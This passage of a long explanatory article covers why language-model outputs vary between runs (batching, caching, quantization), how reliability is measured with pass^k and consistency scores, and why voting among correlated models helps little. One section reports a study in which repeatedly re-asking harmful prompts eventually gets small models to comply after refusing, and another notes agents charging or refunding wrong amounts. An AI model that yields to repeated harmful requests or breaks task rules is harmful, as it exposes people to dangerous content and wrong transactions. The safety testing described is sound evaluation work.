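| Built-in modes of SGLang and vLLM, tested by Xin and colleagues (November 2026) | 67% to 930% |
| *BlockLock* (November 2026) | 5% to 7% |
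| Detent (November 2026) | 4% to 17% |

The tests used different models, chips and workloads, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The worst figures for the built-in modes come from tests in which requests arrived faster than the software could handle them. Detent's figures apply only when engineers have tuned it for the traffic it receives. When it was tuned for a different kind of traffic, it took up to four times as long.

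Detent guarantees identical output only when the model, hardware arrangement and settings stay the same. In metrology terms, it provides repeatability but not reproducibility. Changing the serving software can affect output more than changing the batch. In *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 78.6% on a maths test with two serving programs and 74.1% with a third. For Llama 3.1 8B, the largest gap between programs was 0.22 percentage points.

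### Which tokens are most likely to change

Comparing texts reveals a shift in probability only when the shift changes a token. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the probabilities directly in *Beyond Reproducibility*. They ran four models on three Nvidia chips and one Huawei chip, and processed each test question 50 times alongside varying numbers of other questions. They stopped comparing runs at the first point where any two texts differed, so that every probability they compared followed the same words.

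Over the 50 runs, about 90% of the probabilities for the ten most likely tokens at each step varied by less than 0.01%, and about 1% varied by as much as 5%. The largest variations were in probabilities between roughly 0.2 and 0.8. Larger batches produced more variation. The amount of variation was nearly the same on all four chips and similar for models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

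The scores behind the probabilities varied by similar amounts everywhere, so the pattern comes from the softmax formula. Suppose there are only two possible tokens and rounding raises the first token's score by 0.1 relative to the second's. If the first token's probability was 50%, it would rise to 52.5%, but if it was 99%, it would rise only to about 99.1%.

At temperature zero, a shift of this size changes the text only when two tokens are nearly tied. At higher temperatures, it slightly changes the odds of the random draw even without a near-tie. A long reply also has more places where a near-tie can be decided differently. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the problem is worst for reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer, because a small early difference can lead to a different line of reasoning.

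Fu and colleagues suggest that operators could estimate how repeatable a reply is from a single run by counting the tokens for which another token was almost as likely. This would take much less computation than running the prompt 50 times. They tested only models small enough to run on one chip, and splitting a model across several chips may add variation.

### Stored prompts and compressed models

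Like batching, prefix caching can change the order of the sums. With prefix caching, the server can reuse stored results when a request begins with text it has recently processed. This is especially useful for agents, which send the whole record of their work back to the model at every step.

In *Same Request, Different Answer*, Patodiya (2026) measured how much caching affects reproducibility. The experiment used 80 multi-step agent tasks and ten combinations of model, serving software and compression level. It set the temperature to zero and sent requests one at a time to rule out batching effects. With caching off, every repeat matched exactly, including the probability of each of 277,280 tokens. Turning caching on changed the course of between 36% and 91% of the tasks, depending on the combination.

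Compression made the differences larger. People who run models on their own computers often store each parameter in about 4 bits instead of 16, a technique known as quantization. In the first round of tests on Qwen2.5-7B, cached and uncached runs differed on 36.2% of tasks at 16 bits and on 75.0% at 4 bits. The cache's contents depend on earlier requests, so Patodiya repeated the comparison with the tasks in ten different orders. The averages were 37.4% at 16 bits and 82.5% at 4 bits.

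Compression hardly increased the number of near-ties, which were only about 1.2 times as common at 3 bits as at 16 bits. But the effect of caching on the gap between the top two tokens was 4.9 times as large at 3 bits. When Patodiya converted the 4-bit parameters back to 16-bit format, which kept their rounded values but ran them through the ordinary 16-bit routines, the share of tasks that differed fell to 33.4%. This suggests that most of the extra variation comes from how the software calculates with compressed parameters. Patodiya tested compression only with the program llama.cpp, so other software may behave differently.

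When Patodiya restored the cache to the same state before each run, the cached runs repeated exactly. The uncached runs also repeated exactly, but they still differed from the cached ones. The server's complete input therefore includes what it has stored from earlier requests, which the user normally can't see.

In llama.cpp, much of the difference between repeated cached runs came from a second cache that stores whole conversations and is on by default. In one comparison, two cached runs differed on 38.8% of tasks with this cache on and on 1.2% with it off. Turning it off slowed requests by about 5% on average, while turning off all caching made them take three times as long.

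Caching made the answers less repeatable but not measurably worse. In 20 of 1,300 comparisons on school maths problems, only one of the two runs gave the correct answer. It was the cached run 13 times and the uncached run seven times, a split that could easily be due to chance. The models had between 7 and 14 billion parameters and ran on a single consumer graphics card. Patodiya makes no claim about large commercial services.

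### What commercial providers promise

Customers of a commercial service usually can't control its batches or caches. In 2023 OpenAI introduced a partial substitute, a seed that a developer can send with a request to fix the random draws. OpenAI's *reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* says that the service makes a "best effort" but does not guarantee determinism. The service also returns a system fingerprint, a code that changes when OpenAI updates the configuration of its servers. The document says that outputs "will mostly be identical" if the seed, settings and fingerprint all match. Microsoft's *reproducible output* says that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint match.

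OpenAI may be phasing out the seed parameter. A developer's post on its forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, reports that OpenAI has marked it as deprecated in the Chat Completions interface and doesn't offer it in the Responses interface.

Only some providers and models let developers set the temperature, and even a setting of zero does not guarantee identical answers. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) cite Anthropic's documentation, according to which "results will not be fully deterministic" at temperature 0. They add that hosted services in general do not guarantee determinism.

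Developers can usually choose a specific model version. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) recommends the GPT-6.2 models for products and says the company will regularly update the model behind the name "chat-latest". Choosing a specific version avoids these updates, but batches and caches can still affect the output. For now, exact repetition is mainly available to people who run open-weight models on servers they control.

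### Whether determinism is worth forcing

Joshi and colleagues think that engineers are wrong to pursue a single fixed answer from a language model, because it hides the range of possible answers and their probabilities. They report that tests with one deterministic answer per question made models look more reliable than they were, and missed rare but dangerous replies that appeared when they sampled many answers. The same tests could also underestimate what models can do, because some methods of solving hard problems generate several lines of reasoning and take the most common answer.

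Some researchers distinguish three kinds of stability. Bitwise determinism means exactly the same output every time. Distributional reproducibility means the odds of each output stay the same, as they do for a casino die. Semantic stability means the wording may vary but the meaning doesn't. They would prioritize the last two.

Didenko and colleagues quote Miller's warning against testing models at temperature zero to make the scores less noisy. Suppose a model at temperature 1 has a 60% chance of getting each of 100 true-or-false questions right. It will score about 60, but at temperature zero it will always pick the more likely answer and score 100. If its chance on each question were 40%, it would score 0 at temperature zero.

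Temperature zero can also make the score less precise. Suppose the model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. At temperature 1, a tester can ask each question many times and average the results, which leaves a variance of 1/12 between questions. At temperature zero, every question scores either 0 or 1, so the variance is 1/4, and repeating the questions doesn't reduce it. The tester would need three times as many questions for an equally precise score.

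Batch-invariant computation also works at higher temperatures, so it is compatible with these good arguments against judging a model by its most likely answer alone. In SGLang's deterministic mode, a developer can send a seed with each request. The same prompt and seed should then give the same answer, while a different seed can give a different one. Xin and colleagues found that this worked when every request in the batch used ordinary temperature sampling, but that answers changed when another request in the batch ran at temperature zero or used top-p. With Detent, they sampled 512 answers at temperature 1 and reproduced every one exactly in different batches. A researcher can therefore study the range of a model's answers and still repeat any one of them. Joshi and colleagues want variation to reflect "true model uncertainty rather than uncontrolled numeric noise", and fixing the order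 of the sums removes some of that noise.

They also accept that exact repetition is valuable for debugging and for some scientific audits. A programmer fixing a failure usually starts by reproducing it. Patodiya points out that on a server with caching, a failure may not recur even if the programmer saved the exact request, because the cache has changed.

Keeping a copy of every answer may be enough for an audit, but the copy does not prove which model produced the answer. If the computation is deterministic, an auditor with the same model and set-up can rerun the request and check that the output matches exactly. A mismatch could reveal, for instance, that a company had substituted a cheaper model. Where exact repetition is too expensive, Patodiya recommends at least recording how much of each request came from the cache, so that investigators can see why a repeat might differ.

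The strongest practical case for exact reproducibility so far comes from training. In reinforcement learning, one program has the model write answers, and another recalculates the probabilities of those answers and adjusts the model to make the good ones more likely. If the two programs round differently, the second adjusts a slightly different model from the one that wrote the answers. In one of Xin and colleagues' experiments, the average reward under standard software fell from 0.73 to 0.44 between steps 299 and 500. With Detent, the two programs' probabilities matched exactly and the reward rose to 0.84. The post by He also describes a training run that collapsed when the probabilities didn't match. Either matching them or applying a statistical correction prevented the collapse.

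### Identical answers can be wrong

None of these methods makes a model more accurate. With SGLang's deterministic mode, Qwen3-30B gave identical replies to the 1,319 maths problems at every level of load, and got 84 of them wrong each time. In Patodiya's tests of the uncompressed Qwen2.5-7B, all 200 maths answers repeated exactly, but 17 were wrong, and comparing runs would not have revealed those errors.

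A model that gives the same output every time for one prompt may still give a different output when the wording changes. Joshi and colleagues found that models which seemed perfectly reliable on a standard set of instructions often failed when someone reworded or reordered the instructions. Didenko and colleagues tested 20 models on questions about cultural values that had no right answer, and found that the framing of a question could shift a model's score by more than 20% of the scale, though the models' ranking stayed broadly the same. If a lawyer corrects a typing error in her request for a contract summary, the new summary may leave out the termination fee, even if the original prompt produced a thousand identical summaries that mentioned it.

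## Experiments that repeat a task and count how often it always succeeds

A lawyer who relies on contract summaries cares more that every summary mentions the termination fee than that any two match. To measure this dependability, researchers give a model the same task several times and grade each answer.

### At least once, or every time

Researchers usually report either pass@k, the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in k attempts, or pass^k, the share that it solves in all k. A programmer who can run every attempt and keep one that works needs a high pass@k, while a bank that sends each customer a single answer needs a high pass^k.

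If every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, and the attempts are independent, the formulas are simple:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

If a model is right 97% of the time, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds (pass@4) is 99.9999%. The chance that all four succeed (pass^4) is 88.5%, so the model fails at least once on about one task in nine. The table gives the chance of an unbroken run of successes.

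| Success rate on one attempt | 4 in a row | 16 in a row | 100 in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65.6% | 18.5% | 0.003% |
| 97% | 88.5% | 61.4% | 4.8% |
| 99% | 96.1% | 85.1% | 36.6% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 98.4% | 90.5% |

The same arithmetic applies to a job with many steps. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, has slightly less than a 50% chance of finishing a 23-step job.

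Real results rarely match these figures, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose a model always solves 94 tasks out of 100 and solves each of the other six half the time. Its success rate on a single attempt is still 97%, but its pass^4 is 94.4%. If it always solved 97 tasks and never solved the other three, its pass^4 and pass@4 would both be 97%. A pass^4 well above 88.5% is therefore a sign that the failures are concentrated in certain tasks, which helps users who can tell which tasks those are.

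Pass^4 can't be much lower than 88.5% when all four attempts use the same tasks. If each attempt fails on 3% of tasks, at most 12% of tasks can have a failure, even if no task fails twice, so pass^4 is at least 88%. A lower figure means that the testers required more than four successes or measured the 97% success rate on different tasks.

### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released an exam designed around this stricter way of counting. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues gave 18 models its 544 questions, which most people find easy (*Humanity's First Exam*, 2026). One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Another asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

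The questions come in 136 families, each with an original question, called the seed, and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that a model gets credit for a family only if it answers each question four times and gets all 16 answers right. The models could not search the web or run code.

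The team asked each question six times. It presumably estimated the chance that four answers would all be correct by considering all 15 ways of choosing four of the six. If a model got five right and one wrong, five of those 15 choices contain no mistake, so its estimated chance on that question would be one in three.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. When every answer in a family had to be right, they averaged 85.8%. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, fell from 97.8% to 92.4%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% on the stricter measure, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

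The average of 85.8% is below the 88% minimum for four attempts because each family requires 16 correct answers. If those 16 were independent, a model with a 97% success rate would get a whole family right only 61% of the time. The actual results were much better, so the mistakes must have been concentrated in certain families. The five best models each solved every family at least once, so their mistakes were on questions they could answer but sometimes got wrong.

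Astra gives a wrong answer about one time in 45 when asked one of these questions once. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, writes that roughly one in thirteen easy questions still trips up the best model, but that is the rate for whole families of questions.

Kelly and colleagues classed 73% of the wrong answers as errors of visual perception. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the model misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of all wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23%. Pictures accompany 316 of the 544 questions, or 58%, so a question with a picture was at least about twice as likely to go wrong as one without. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text and symbols.

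In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), models answered each of 161 questions about scientific images three times. Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first, with all three answers right on 103 questions (64%). Models with similar pass@3 rates, the share of questions answered correctly at least once in three tries, differed in how often they got all three right.

### Questions chosen because a model had failed them

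Kelly and colleagues tried each candidate seed four times on each of five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and kept the seed only if at least one answer was wrong. The exam's scores therefore do not measure how often models answer easy questions correctly in general.

An invented example shows how much such a filter can raise the measured error rate. Suppose models get 9,000 questions wrong once in 1,000 attempts on average and another 1,000 questions wrong once in 10, so the average error rate is about 1.1%. If the filter keeps every question missed at least once in 20 attempts, it keeps about 178 of the easier questions and 878 of the harder ones, and the average error rate among them is 8.3%. A reader who took 8.3% as the rate for all 10,000 questions would think the models make errors nearly eight times as often as they do.

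The effect is probably smaller for the exam's top-scoring models, since they are newer than the models used to filter the questions. Their success rate on ordinary easy questions is still likely above 96% to 98%. The filtering is less of a problem for the exam's other purposes, which are finding where models make mistakes and comparing their consistency on those questions.

Google DeepMind is also running a competition, open until December 15, for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. If future versions of the exam use the winning questions, models could improve steadily without their scores rising.

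### Fifteen agents, five runs each

An agent can be inconsistent in more ways than a model that answers one question. In the Princeton University study that proposed the four dimensions of reliability introduced earlier (consistency, robustness, predictability and safety), Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, in which the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26.

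Each agent attempted each task five times. The team set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it. Much of the variation therefore came from other sources, such as the batch effects described in the previous section. In further runs, the team reworded the instructions, made the agents' software tools fail 20% of the time, and changed the format of the data. They also asked each agent how confident it was and used a language model to check the records for broken rules.

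To measure outcome consistency, they averaged the consistency score from the first section over all T tasks:

C = (1/T) Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

Here pₜ is the share of successful runs on task t. If an agent solves a task four times in five, pₜ is 0.8, and its score for that task is (1.6 − 1)², or 0.36.

| Successes in five runs | Consistency score |
|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 |

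The large drop from 1 to 0.36 after one failure is easier to understand if the score is read as a measure of agreement between runs. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time, two of its runs have the same outcome 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Two tosses of a fair coin agree 50% of the time. The formula rescales agreement so that the coin scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1, which puts 68% at 0.36.

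With only five runs, luck also raises the scores somewhat. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.2 instead of 0.

The score distinguishes between agents with the same average success rate. Suppose one agent always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100, while another solves each of the 100 tasks 60% of the time. Both average 60%. The first has a consistency of 1 and a pass^5 of 60%, and its owner can give the other 40 tasks to a person. The second has a consistency of 0.04 and a pass^5 of 8%, but its pass@5 is 99%, so it would be the better choice for anyone who could check the results and keep the good ones.

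Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved only slightly across models released over 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low for all the models. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions on each run but in a different order. Many still had trouble when the same instruction was reworded.

Recent agents' stated confidence matched their actual success rates more closely than earlier agents' did, and the most capable agents broke far fewer rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

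The small overall gain is compatible with these improvements, partly because of how the team calculated the score. The score leaves out safety, so a fall in violations can't raise it. Most agents already coped well with failing tools and changed formats, so those parts of the score had little room to rise. A third of the consistency component measures whether the agent takes the same path each time, and another third measures whether it uses the same amount of computing, though a customer waiting for a refund may not care about either.

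Matching confidence more closely to success rates is also of limited help. An agent that reports 70% confidence in every task and succeeds at 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its user still can't tell which results to check. The agents' ability to distinguish their successes from their failures generally improved on τ-bench. On GAIA it did not improve noticeably, and in some of the newest models it got worse.

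### Whether better models will solve the problem

In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate study until models are perfect, because two models with the same accuracy can differ in whether their failures fall on a fixed set of tasks or shift unpredictably between tasks. They are answering the objection that a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. They accept this for a model that always succeeds, since it is perfectly consistent and can truthfully claim complete confidence every time, but they say current models are far from perfect on realistic agent tasks.

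Google DeepMind's exam gives the objection some support. The three models with the highest single-attempt scores also took the top three places, in the same order, when every answer had to be right. If the attempts are independent, raising the success rate from 97% to 99% lifts the chance of 16 correct answers in a row from 61% to 85%, as the earlier table shows.

The success rate a model needs depends on how often people use it and whether anyone checks its work. A model that succeeds 99.9% of the time has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 uses without a failure. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a useful assistant to a person who reviews its output, but unacceptable if it works alone.

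Consistency can also fall as a model improves. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, and suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. The formula may contribute to this result, because an agent that always fails at a hard task gets a consistency score of 1, while a better agent that solves it half the time gets 0. Low consistency can therefore mean that a model is halfway to mastering a task. The study's newest models date from mid-2026, so it can't show whether later ones have passed that stage.

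### Refusals that don't always hold

When a model is supposed to refuse a request for dangerous instructions, a user can ask again after each refusal and needs only one success. The developer therefore has to worry about the user's pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

Safety tests often put each harmful request to a model only once or a few times. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) repeats each prompt many times, an approach borrowed from hardware engineers, who stress a component repeatedly to expose hidden faults. In its first experiment, Gemma 3N, a small Google model, answered each prompt 100 times at each temperature. It gave an unsafe or otherwise unacceptable answer 7.6% of the time at temperature 1 and 5.5% at temperature zero, so most of the failures remained at the lower temperature.

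Broadwater then gave about 225 prompts to four models: Gemma 3N, GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each model attempted each prompt three times at temperature zero. Overall, 14.4% of the answers were failures, but 81.7% of the prompt-model pairs had none. If every pair had been equally likely to fail, only about 63% would have had no failures. The failures were therefore clustered, as in Google DeepMind's exam.

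In the longer test, each model answered each prompt 100 times at temperature zero, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. Some prompts that had looked safe in the short test produced occasional failures, and on some the models switched between refusing and complying. Models with similar scores in the short test had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two, although the two tests also scored the answers differently.

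If the attempts are independent, testing each prompt three times gives the right average failure rate over many such tests, only less precisely than a longer test would. Broadwater's conclusion that short tests systematically underestimate the risk is therefore too strong as a claim about averages. However, a short test can't reliably identify the risky prompts. A prompt that fails 5% of the time has an 86% chance of passing three attempts without a failure, but less than a 1% chance of passing 100. Even after 100 attempts without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of three.

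These models are small or old, so the percentages are a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026. The calculation about short tests applies to any model whose answers vary.

### The same client on two different days

A model can give nearly the same answer every time it receives a prompt and still give very different answers to the same person. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) measured these two kinds of variation separately. They asked seven models what share of savings each of 800 real American households should hold in stocks. Each prompt gave facts such as age, income and wealth, along with how much financial risk the household said it would take, on a four-point scale from substantial to none.

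The households came from a survey that asked the same people this question in 2007 and 2009. For each household, Bakshi and colleagues wrote two prompts that were identical except for the risk answer. For 200 of the households, they also sent each prompt twice.

| Model | Average change when the prompt was repeated (percentage points) | Average change when the risk answer changed (percentage points) |
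|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.6 | 35.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.0 | 24.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.0 | 32.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.5 | 34.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.7 | 34.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.8 | 27.4 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 4.2 | 34.3 |

The left-hand column shows variation between runs, and the right-hand column shows sensitivity to the input. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the most repeatable of the seven models and also the most sensitive to a changed answer. Asking it three times, as Fowler advises for numbers, would have produced almost the same figure each time. Setting the temperature to zero did not detectably change the models' sensitivity.

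Some sensitivity is desirable, because a client who becomes more cautious should get more cautious advice. But people's answers also change for other reasons. In the survey, 41% of households chose a different answer after two years. Some of them had probably changed their minds, since the 2008 financial crisis fell between the two interviews. However, in a separate study in Berlin, with no crisis in between, 34% of people moved by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 10 within six months.

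Bakshi and colleagues used classical test theory, which treats an answer as a person's true attitude plus random error, to estimate how much the advice should move. The correlation between the two survey answers was 0.47, and the other facts about a household accounted for 21% of the variation in its answer. The share of a changed answer that an adviser should take at face value is then

(0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.33

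If a client's answer moves by one level, the adviser's estimate of the client's attitude should move by about a third of a level. By this standard, the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as it should have. This result assumes, among other things, that the change between 2007 and 2009 was mostly error. If the answers were much more reliable, with a correlation of 0.8, the advice from six of the models would still move 30% to 50% too much, but Claude Sonnet 5.5's would move by about the right amount.

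The team also tested what happened when the adviser asked the client about the change. When the models advised without asking, a one-level change in the answer moved the advice by 33.5 points on average. If the adviser asked first and the client admitted to picking the wrong statement, the advice ended up 1.9 points from where it had been before the change. If the client confirmed the change, the advice moved at least as far as it had without the question. The clients' replies were scripted and clear, and real people may be vaguer.

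Simply telling the models that such answers are unreliable worked less well. It roughly halved their response to both mistakes and real changes, and it led them to recommend putting 22% in stocks, instead of 4%, for clients who had said they would take no risk.

### How consistent people are

It would be unfair to hold a model to a standard that no professional meets. Four people checked each seed question in Google DeepMind's exam, which includes only the questions that at least three of them got right. Even so, Faisal reports that their average accuracy was 90.8%, which is below the 96% to 98% of the best models on a single attempt.

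Each person answered only once, so nobody knows how often they would have got all 16 answers in a family right. If their errors were independent and the variants were as hard as the seeds, the figure would be about 21%. If each person always failed on the same families and never on others, it would be 90.8%. Even that upper limit is below GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4%. The exam is therefore weak evidence that people are more dependable on these questions. It is better evidence that models and people find different questions hard, because the exam excluded any question that most of the human checkers got wrong.

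The repeated human answers in the financial audit came from clients describing themselves, months or years apart. A model given the same prompt twice has had no new experiences in between, so its consistency is hard to compare with theirs. Bakshi and colleagues did not test human advisers, but they cite a study by Rumpf and colleagues in which a language model's advice responded to a client's stated risk tolerance about three times as strongly as human advisers' did. They also cite evidence that human advisers often recommend similar portfolios to quite different clients, which would make their advice steadier but also worse for some clients.

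To compare a lawyer with the model directly, researchers would give her the same contract twice, weeks apart and mixed in with others so that she didn't recognise it. They would then count how often both of her summaries mentioned the termination fee, and do the same for the model.

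## Engineered systems that get dependable results from a variable part

Some programs make random choices and can give different answers on different runs, yet people trust them with important work. One is the Miller–Rabin test, which checks whether a large number is prime (divisible only by 1 and itself). Encryption software needs primes with hundreds of digits, and trying every possible divisor of such a number would take far too long.

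### A random test with a proved limit

The test relies on rules that hold for every prime. If n is prime and b is a whole number from 1 to n − 1, then bⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. For n = 15 and b = 2, 2¹⁴ is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 can't be prime. In each round, the program picks a base b at random and checks this rule and a stricter one about square roots. If either rule fails, the number is certainly composite (not prime). Otherwise, the number passes the round.

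Rabin's primality test checks a number against a randomly chosen base in each round. A prime passes every round, but some bases also let a composite number pass. For 91, which is 7 × 13, 18 of the 90 possible bases do so. Rabin (1980) proved in *Probabilistic Algorithm for Testing Primality* that at most a quarter of the bases do so for any composite number above 4. The chance that a composite number passes 20 rounds is at most (1/4)²⁰, or less than one in a trillion.

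Rabin's limit holds for each number separately, not as an average over easy and hard ones. One of the hardest he reports is 652,969,351, for which 24.9% of bases give the wrong answer. No comparable proof exists for language models, so a model that gets 99% of contracts right might still get one particular contract wrong almost every time.

The rounds also have to be independent. The program picks a fresh base each time, so a composite number that passed one round is no more likely to pass the next. Twenty rounds with the same base would be no better than one. A fixed list of bases is also risky, because someone who knows the list could look for a composite that passes them all. *Prime and Prejudice*, by Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues, studies primality testing when a possibly malicious party supplies the numbers, as a server can in some secure messaging systems.

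Rabin points out that the tiny probability of error describes the procedure and not the number, which either is prime or isn't. With 30 rounds, that probability is below one in a billion billion, which he thought small compared with how often computers malfunction.

### Voting among unreliable parts

Engineers can also combine several unreliable parts and use the majority result. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could be reliable even though its parts sometimes fail. One of his methods sends each signal along a bundle of lines and uses the value that nearly all of them carry, so a few faulty lines don't change the result.

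Suppose three parts each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, and their failures are independent. All three are right 72.9% of the time and exactly two are right 24.3%, so the majority is right 97.2% of the time. If the parts always fail together, the majority is right 90% of the time, the same as one part alone. The middle column below shows the case where half of each part's failures come from a cause that affects all three at once.

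| Number of parts | Independent failures | Half of failures shared | All failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 94.2% | 90% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 94.9% | 90% |
| Very many | nearly 100% | nearly 95% | 90% |

Software engineers tried to apply this idea by having separate teams write programs to the same specification and taking a vote among the outputs. Copies of one program would all contain the same mistakes, but the engineers hoped that separately written programs would contain different ones. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this and found that the programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the 27 programs, written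 independently at two universities, were each extremely reliable, but that several often failed on the same input.

Separately written programs can fail on the same inputs more often than they would by chance, even if the programmers never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are tricky, and each program fails only on a random half of those. Each program then fails on 0.5% of all inputs. If the failures were independent across all inputs, two programs would fail together on 0.0025% of them, but they actually fail together on 0.25%, which is 100 times as often.

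Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently at the reliability life-critical software needs. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Confirming this would take as much testing as confirming the same figure for a single program.

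According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), cost was a major obstacle to N-version programming, which attracted interest mostly for safety-critical systems. Language models have made extra versions of a program cheap to produce, so people have started experimenting with the method again.

### How often language models make the same mistake

Language models from different companies learn from much of the same material, so they may share mistakes too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they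 came from different companies.

Those models are now old, but newer studies show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because one wrong option was especially tempting. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct models were often outvoted.

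Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had given. To estimate how many independent judges the panel was worth, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors, which was 0.391. The nine judges were therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and at this correlation adding more judges could not raise that number above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%, whereas a panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Some of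 these errors may be reasonable readings, since people disagreed about many of the sentences.

A vote among models can't produce a right answer that none of them gave. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and every model failed on the same 17. A vote among them could therefore score at most 94.8%. The number of shared failures was about twice that predicted from the correlations between pairs of models, though 17 cases are too few for a precise estimate.

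Correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all the models fail on the same problem. Suppose three models each miss two of four problems, and each pair has one miss in common. All three may have missed the same problem, and each may have missed one other problem that the other two solved. Or each pair may have shared a miss on a different problem, so that no problem was missed by all three.

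People often suggest combining models from different developers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open-weight models, using simple detectors that read a true-or-false verdict from each model's internal calculations. Pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the rate at which both detectors accepted the same false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

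The gain was small because shared errors also depend on how often each model is wrong. If two models each accept a share p of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of r, they both accept the same false claim with probability

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If two models each have an error rate of 20%, both will be wrong 9.8% of the time when the correlation between their errors is 0.36, and 8.2% of the time when it is 0.26. Halving each model's error rate to 10% would help much more than lowering the correlation to 0.26, since both would then be wrong 4.2% of the time even at a correlation of 0.36.

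### A million steps without an error

Voting works much better when the errors are random slips. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). A model that got each move right 99.9% of the time would have practically no chance of finishing.

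The MAKER system prompted GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, for one move at a time. Each request contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move. MAKER repeated the request until one answer had appeared three more times than any other, then went on to the next move. It discarded overlong and badly formatted answers because they were more likely to be wrong.

If the model gives the right move with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, the right move wins the vote with probability

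1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

where k is the required lead. For p = 99.9%, this gives:

| Required lead | Chance of a wrong move at one step | Chance of finishing without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 | about 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

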